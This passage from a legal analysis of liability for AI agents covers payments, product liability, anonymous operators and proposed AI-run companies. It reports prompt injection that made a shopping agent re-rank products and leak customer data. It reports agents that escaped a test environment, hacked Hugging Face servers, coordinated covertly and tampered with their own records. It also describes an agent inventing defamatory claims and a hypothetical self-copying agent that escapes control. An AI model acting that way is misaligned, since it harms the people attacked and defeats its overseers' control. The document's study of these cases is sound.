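If a stranger hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, the agent's order still carries a genuine signature and may stay within the limit. Visa's clause suggests that the cardholder should pay, but card rules can't take away her statutory rights. She could argue that the stranger was the real buyer and had no authority, though the bank would reply that she had chosen to let the agent pay.

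*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested this weakness on a shopping agent that used AP2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Simple adversarial prompts changed which products the agent ranked highest and made it reveal private customer data, though newer models may resist better. The tests did not need to break any cryptography, so a customer who approved the manipulated recommendation would still produce valid mandates. Otsuka and colleagues observe that verifying what an agent is with a credential does not guarantee how it will behave.

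### Agent wallets

All these rules assume a bank or card company that knows its customer, but an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can pay without either. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced a protocol for such payments, x402, in May 2025. The agent requests something from a website, and the site replies with a price and a payment address. The agent signs a transfer with the wallet's private key and repeats the request with the signed transfer attached. The site, or a company working for it, verifies the transfer and has it recorded on a blockchain.

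*Protocol Deep Dive* notes that a transfer from such a wallet costs a fraction of a cent on some networks, which makes it practical to charge for a single web request. Card fees would be larger than the payment.

The buyer gives up most of her protection in return. If Ada's customer paid this way and the wrong size arrived, she could ask the illustrator for a refund or sue, but no bank could reverse the payment. If someone stole the wallet's key, the loss would normally be hers. The US and EU refund rules place duties on financial institutions, and no institution runs a wallet she controls herself. In January 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed applying Regulation E to some digital-currency accounts, but it withdrew the proposal in May. Some wallets enforce spending limits in code, which caps her losses.

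The payment leaves a public record of the amount and both addresses. Investigators can often follow the money to an exchange that has checked its customer's identity, and the issuers of some dollar-backed coins can freeze them. Tracing or freezing the money takes time and expertise, and few people would go to that trouble over a $25 poster. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* adds that there is "no settled way to unwind a payment that went wrong" once money has moved through a chain of agents.

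AP2 can work with any payment method, so a customer could also attach a mandate to a cryptocurrency payment. But Ada's shop could identify the customer only if a trusted issuer had vouched for the customer's key.

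## When the operator blames the agent or cannot be found

Signatures and mandates can prove that an agent placed an order or sent a message. An operator may accept this proof but still refuse to pay, arguing that nobody told the agent to do it. In other cases, the victim cannot find the operator.

### The defence that the AI acted alone

California bars this defence by a statute, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under the text published by Public.Law as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The word "used" clearly covers Ada's illustrator, and "developed" covers the company that trained the model.

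The statute prevents the illustrator from arguing that "Ada did it by itself", but Ada's rival would still have to prove every element of defamation, including fault. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows that defendants may still present evidence on causation, on whether the harm was foreseeable, and on how far other people were to blame. The illustrator could therefore argue that Ada had published 300 harmless posts and that nothing suggested the next one would accuse anybody of theft. Lawyers will probably argue that the harm was unforeseeable wherever they would once have argued that the agent acted by itself.

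The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which worried that the bill might lead courts to exclude any evidence about an AI system. Later amendments clarified that defendants keep their other defences. The committee knew of no defendant who had won by blaming the AI, and its only example of an attempt is Air Canada's failed argument about its chatbot. AB 316 may save claimants some time and legal fees, but it will rarely decide who wins.

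### Liability when no employee did wrong

Mackey's *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?* explains why vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs, does not make an operator liable for its AI agent. The doctrine passes liability to the employer only when a human employee or agent is responsible for the harm in the first place. Ada is not a person and cannot commit a legal wrong, so there is no liability to pass to its operator.

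A court could get round this by asking whether Ada's act would have been wrongful if a human assistant had done it. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested a similar test to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. He was discussing the July attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the attack, they would read like a confession.

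An employer is not liable for everything an employee does. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. Walmart is generally not vicariously liable, because the killings are not part of the job. MJ Rathbun's operator would find it harder to disown the agent's article, because the operator had told the agent to blog about its dealings on GitHub.

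Operators can also be liable for their own carelessness, which avoids the problem of the missing employee. In *Ponticas v. K.M.S. Investments* (1983), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a verdict against apartment owners who had hired a manager without properly checking his past. He used the passkey they gave him to enter a tenant's home and attack her. The claim was about the hiring, so it didn't depend on whether the owners wanted or expected the attack. An operator who gives an untested agent a public blog makes a similar choice, though with much less at stake.

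Negligence works badly where liability depends on what somebody intended. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), warn that rules based on intent could in effect immunise the use of AI, because a program has no intentions of the human kind. They would apply objective standards instead. A court could presume that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts, or ask whether the behaviour met a standard of reasonable care. In either case, the people who design, deploy and use the program would be responsible for it.

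For an operator like Ada's, this is a good approach in most disputes because it depends on what precautions were available, not on anyone's state of mind. But it cannot replace the actual malice test for public figures, which comes from the US Constitution.

Strict liability goes further and requires no proof of carelessness. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm recommended it to Congress for AI cyber incidents that cause serious injury or death. It would change less than one might expect for agents that only publish and trade, because a seller who breaks a contract already has to pay without such proof, and American courts could not apply strict liability to most libels. Arbel and colleagues point out that anyone who risks liability by using AI has a reason to make the agent's actions hard to trace, and a stricter rule makes that reason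 stronger.

### The EU's product liability rules

The European Union has chosen strict liability for defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the previous rules. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. If the evidence is too technical for the claimant, a court can presume the defect or the link, and it can order the company to disclose relevant evidence.

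The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data that the victim did not use professionally. If a defect caused a hosted agent to delete a customer's family photographs, she could claim for them. Ada's rival could not claim for lost orders or a damaged reputation, because the directive covers neither. OpenClaw itself is probably outside the directive too, because the directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

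Mackey notes another limit, that an agent can cause harm without being defective. Ada might work as its maker promised and still repeat a false rumour. The European Commission had planned a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it after industry criticism.

In the United States, a September 2025 Senate bill would also classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). The CLAIM Act, an October 2026 House proposal, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

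### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The Hugging Face attack exposed a similar problem in criminal law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the evaluator METR found that about 700 agents carried it out, and that more than 1,200 had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. A human who did the same would almost certainly face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. But prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to hack anything. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not rely on the act in its current form. Another lawyer, Elimu Kajunju, thought only the first company this happened to could plead ignorance.

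Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close this gap. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) says the plan would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. It adds that operators would be liable only if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage, and that both federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

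"Should have known" is an objective standard of the kind Ayres and Balkin favour, but the bill would apply it only to developers. The standard seems right for a large company with a testing department. But because it would not apply to operators, an operator who ignores an agent would be harder to convict than one who watches it closely. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not have affected MJ Rathbun's article or the sale of Robb's keyboard.

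### Finding an anonymous operator

None of these rules helps a victim who has nobody to sue. In the United States, the victim can file a lawsuit against "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to subpoena companies that may know the operator's name.

Courts first check that the claim is serious, because the Constitution protects anonymous speech. In *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required the plaintiff to try to notify the anonymous writer, identify the exact statements and produce evidence for each part of the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the writer's right to anonymity. Delaware's Supreme Court set a similar test in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), but excused public figures from proving actual malice at this stage, because they can hardly show what an unknown person believed.

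If Shambaugh had sued over the MJ Rathbun article, he could have listed the details he says the agent invented and given evidence that they were false. With the judge's permission, he would have started by subpoenaing GitHub's sign-up and login records. An internet address in those records leads to an internet provider or a server company, which may know who pays the bill. Each step needs another subpoena. Many services keep login records for only a few months, so a victim who waits half a year to sue may find that the records have been deleted.

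| Record holder | What it may know | Where the trail can end |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Email address, login times, internet addresses | A throwaway email address and a service that hides the operator's location |
| Email or internet provider | Recovery phone number; subscriber's name | Deleted logs; a foreign company that ignores the subpoena |
| Server company | Customer's name and payment card | Payment in cryptocurrency; an agent on a home computer |
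| Model developer | Billing details; possibly the text of the session | An open-weight model on the operator's own hardware |
| Cryptocurrency exchange | The customer's verified identity | Coins that never passed through an exchange that checks identities |

The victim also has to know which model developer to ask. Shambaugh learned that the agent had used models from several developers, and he learned it only from the operator. The federal Stored Communications Act stops many online services from giving private litigants the contents of a customer's messages, although they may reveal who the customer is. It is less clear how far the law covers a model developer's logs.

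Running an open-weight model at home and paying in cryptocurrency do not hide the operator's internet connection. To stay anonymous, an operator has to block every means of identification in the table for as long as the agent runs, and a single login from home can identify them. Operators who planned from the start to stay hidden might manage this, but most hobbyists probably would not, especially since their agents carry a file that describes the user and might quote from it to a stranger.

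If the operator lives abroad, the victim has to identify them and then enforce a judgment in another country. To identify the operator, a foreign victim can ask a US court to order an American platform to disclose its records for use in a case at home, and English courts can make similar orders against companies that have become involved in someone else's wrongdoing. Enforcing the judgment is harder. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, American courts will not enforce a foreign libel judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as well as the First Amendment does, or the claimant would have won under American law too. Libel claims are much easier to win under English law, so an English victim of an American operator could win in London but be unable to collect any damages.

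Some operators have no money. A John Doe case can cost thousands of dollars before anyone learns the defendant's name, and few lawyers will take one on for a share of the damages if the defendant may turn out to be a student who can't pay.

### When the owner is known

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had none of these problems when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had announced in July that the agents were its own. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI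 lab has identified.

The dispute will probably be about foreseeability, which AB 316 allows both sides to argue. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). There are many records to examine, but some need care because the agents tried to tamper with their own records.

Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, contrasts the case with an agent that belongs to nobody. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, imagines an agent called Lucy that starts in a laboratory or on a teenager's laptop, opens a cryptocurrency wallet that only it controls, and copies itself to a rented server. He says that no such agent has yet been documented but that no current technology would prevent one. He may be underestimating the difficulty, because Lucy would have to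 keep earning enough to pay for the server. If it couldn't pay, the server company would switch it off without needing to know who owned it.

An abandoned agent is a more ordinary possibility. If Ada's illustrator died, Ada might go on selling posters until the payment card expired. Customers could bring a claim against the estate if they could find it.

### Registration, insurance and deposits

Most proposals for dealing with missing operators try to put a name or some money in place before anything goes wrong.

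Compulsory registration would put the operator's name on record. Supporters compare it to the "know your customer" rules, which require banks to identify customers when they open an account because customers are hard to find after a fraud. A register would also help regulators who want to license agents for risky work such as medicine or finance. But like voluntary identifiers, it would miss dishonest operators unless services turned unregistered agents away. A draft of the *AI AGENT Act* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) proposed a milder version, in which the Federal Trade Commission would keep a registry of trusted agents.

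To compensate victims, Mackey proposes that those who deploy high-risk AI either buy compulsory insurance or pay into a shared fund, on the model of New Zealand's no-fault accident scheme. Victims would get paid sooner and would not have to prove what went wrong inside a model. Insurers would charge more for badly supervised agents, giving operators a reason to take care. Mackey admits that this would take years of international coordination and would fit poorly with the American practice of settling such matters in court.

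A shared fund is more useful than individual insurance policies when the operator is missing, because an operator who hides will not have bought a policy. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers pay for, has long compensated people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. The revised EU directive also lets member states use compensation schemes when nobody liable for a defective product can pay.

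Extending the motor scheme for hit-and-run victims to libel would be risky. A hit-and-run victim can show physical injuries, but a dishonest business could set up an anonymous agent, have it publish lies about the business and claim on the fund. Insured drivers also pay for the motor scheme through their premiums, and there is no comparable group of insured agent operators yet.

Deposits would suit small traders better. A marketplace could hold $500 from each new seller that uses an agent and return it after a year without unpaid refunds. That would cover 20 undelivered posters at $25 each without anyone having to go to court. It would not cover the rival shop's losses, which could be far larger.

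### Making hosts cut off untraceable agents

A hosting company can stop an agent without identifying anyone, so it is the obvious choice for dealing with one like Lucy. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, mainly for security reasons. A law for agents could go further and require hosting companies to shut down any agent whose owner they cannot trace.

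Hosts would object that they rent out computers and often don't know what runs on them. They would probably respond by demanding identity documents from every customer, or by shutting customers down at the first complaint, even when it comes from someone the customer has criticized. Determined operators could move to a host in another country or run the agent at home.

A narrower duty avoids much of this. When a host or platform receives a credible complaint about an agent, it could ask the account holder to reply within, say, 48 hours, and suspend the agent if nobody does. The holder would only have to show that a human was in charge, and could stay anonymous to the public. MJ Rathbun's operator might have answered such a message and carried on, but would have known that somebody was watching. An abandoned agent would be suspended after two days. Lucy could write a convincing reply itself,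 so for serious complaints the host would need better proof, such as a video call or an identity check.

### Companies run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose a more ambitious solution that starts by distinguishing two kinds of identity. Thin identity links an AI's actions to a human. Thick identity separates AI agents from one another, so that the law can reward or punish the right one.

They illustrate thin and thick identity with a story set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant improve his home internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults other companies' models and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's access points. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that approved the connection. Thin identity would let the FBI identify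 the human who sent that agent, while thick identity would settle whether the seventeen copies count as one wrongdoer or seventeen.

Arbel and colleagues think thin identity is not enough because a careful owner often can't predict or watch everything an agent does. In the Walmart example, the law provides for punishing the killer as well as examining what the company could have done. To deter an AI in the same way, the penalty has to fall on the system whose goals led to the harm. They compare this to twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, punishing Anna won't change how Betty behaves. If both are content whenever either of them succeeds, the law has to punish them together.

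Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Suppose Ada's shop became one. The illustrator would register as its owner and give Ada, as manager, a digital certificate that identifies the company. Ada would present the certificate whenever it signed a contract or spent the company's money. Ada could also give a helper agent limited permission, for example to buy up to $50 of packaging. If an agent made a deal without the certificate, the law would not treat the deal as the company's.

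The certificate provides thin identity, because every valid act can be traced to a registered human owner. Thick identity should follow from self-interest. An AI needs money and computing power whatever its goals, and the A-corp would hold both, so its managers would be careful to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Badly run A-corps would lose their assets and disappear. The surviving A-corps would each behave like a single agent, and would avoid harming people because damages would come out of their own resources.

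Thin identity looks much more secure for trade than for publishing. A supplier can refuse to ship until it sees the certificate, so an A-corp that wants supplies has to identify itself. But readers can read a blog post without checking a certificate. If Ada wanted to attack a rival, it could publish the article unsigned, and the rival would again have to subpoena platforms.

Thick identity is more speculative. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal penalties change. It shows that a model can respond to a penalty it reads about, but not that companies run by AIs would settle into stable characters. The OpenClaw agents that Shapira and colleagues tested rarely pursued goals of their own unless someone told them to. Fining an agent like that would mainly deter its owner.

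Arbel and colleagues answer the objection that they treat software as a person by saying that their argument is practical and does not depend on AI being conscious. Even bacteria change course when the nutrients around them change, so something can respond to incentives without having a mind. The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, partly because they could move to whichever country regulates them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments can impose the rules at points these businesses cannot avoid, such as access to American customers and computing power. They also expect too few owners to set up A-corps voluntarily, so the law would have to require it.

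### Would the company shield its owner?

The main argument against any legal personality for AI is that creators and operators could use it to avoid responsibility. Mackey reports this view from critics, who also say that an AI cannot go to jail and can pay damages only with money from a human or an insurer. Supporters see this protection from liability as an advantage, because limited liability has long encouraged people to start businesses.

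Under the A-corp proposal, owners could still be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. That matches ordinary company law, which protects owners from the company's debts but not from claims about their own negligence. The rival shop could therefore sue the illustrator for letting Ada publish unread posts.

Ada's customers would lose more. Today the illustrator is the seller and owes every refund personally. If an A-corp sold the posters, failed to deliver 40 of them and had only $300 in its account, the customers would share that $300 although they were owed $1,000. The illustrator could already get much the same protection by forming an ordinary limited company, but A-corps would make such shortfalls much more common. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by requiring each A-corp to keep a deposit or carry insurance in proportion to its sales.

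The owner's registration also has to be genuine. The United States passed a law in 2021 that required most small companies to report their real owners, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies in March 2025. An A-corp register with the same exemption would often identify only another company as the owner. Even with good checks, an agent like Lucy could pay somebody to register as its owner. That person might not be able to pay much compensation, but a victim could at least sue them for negligence if they had failed to supervise the agent.
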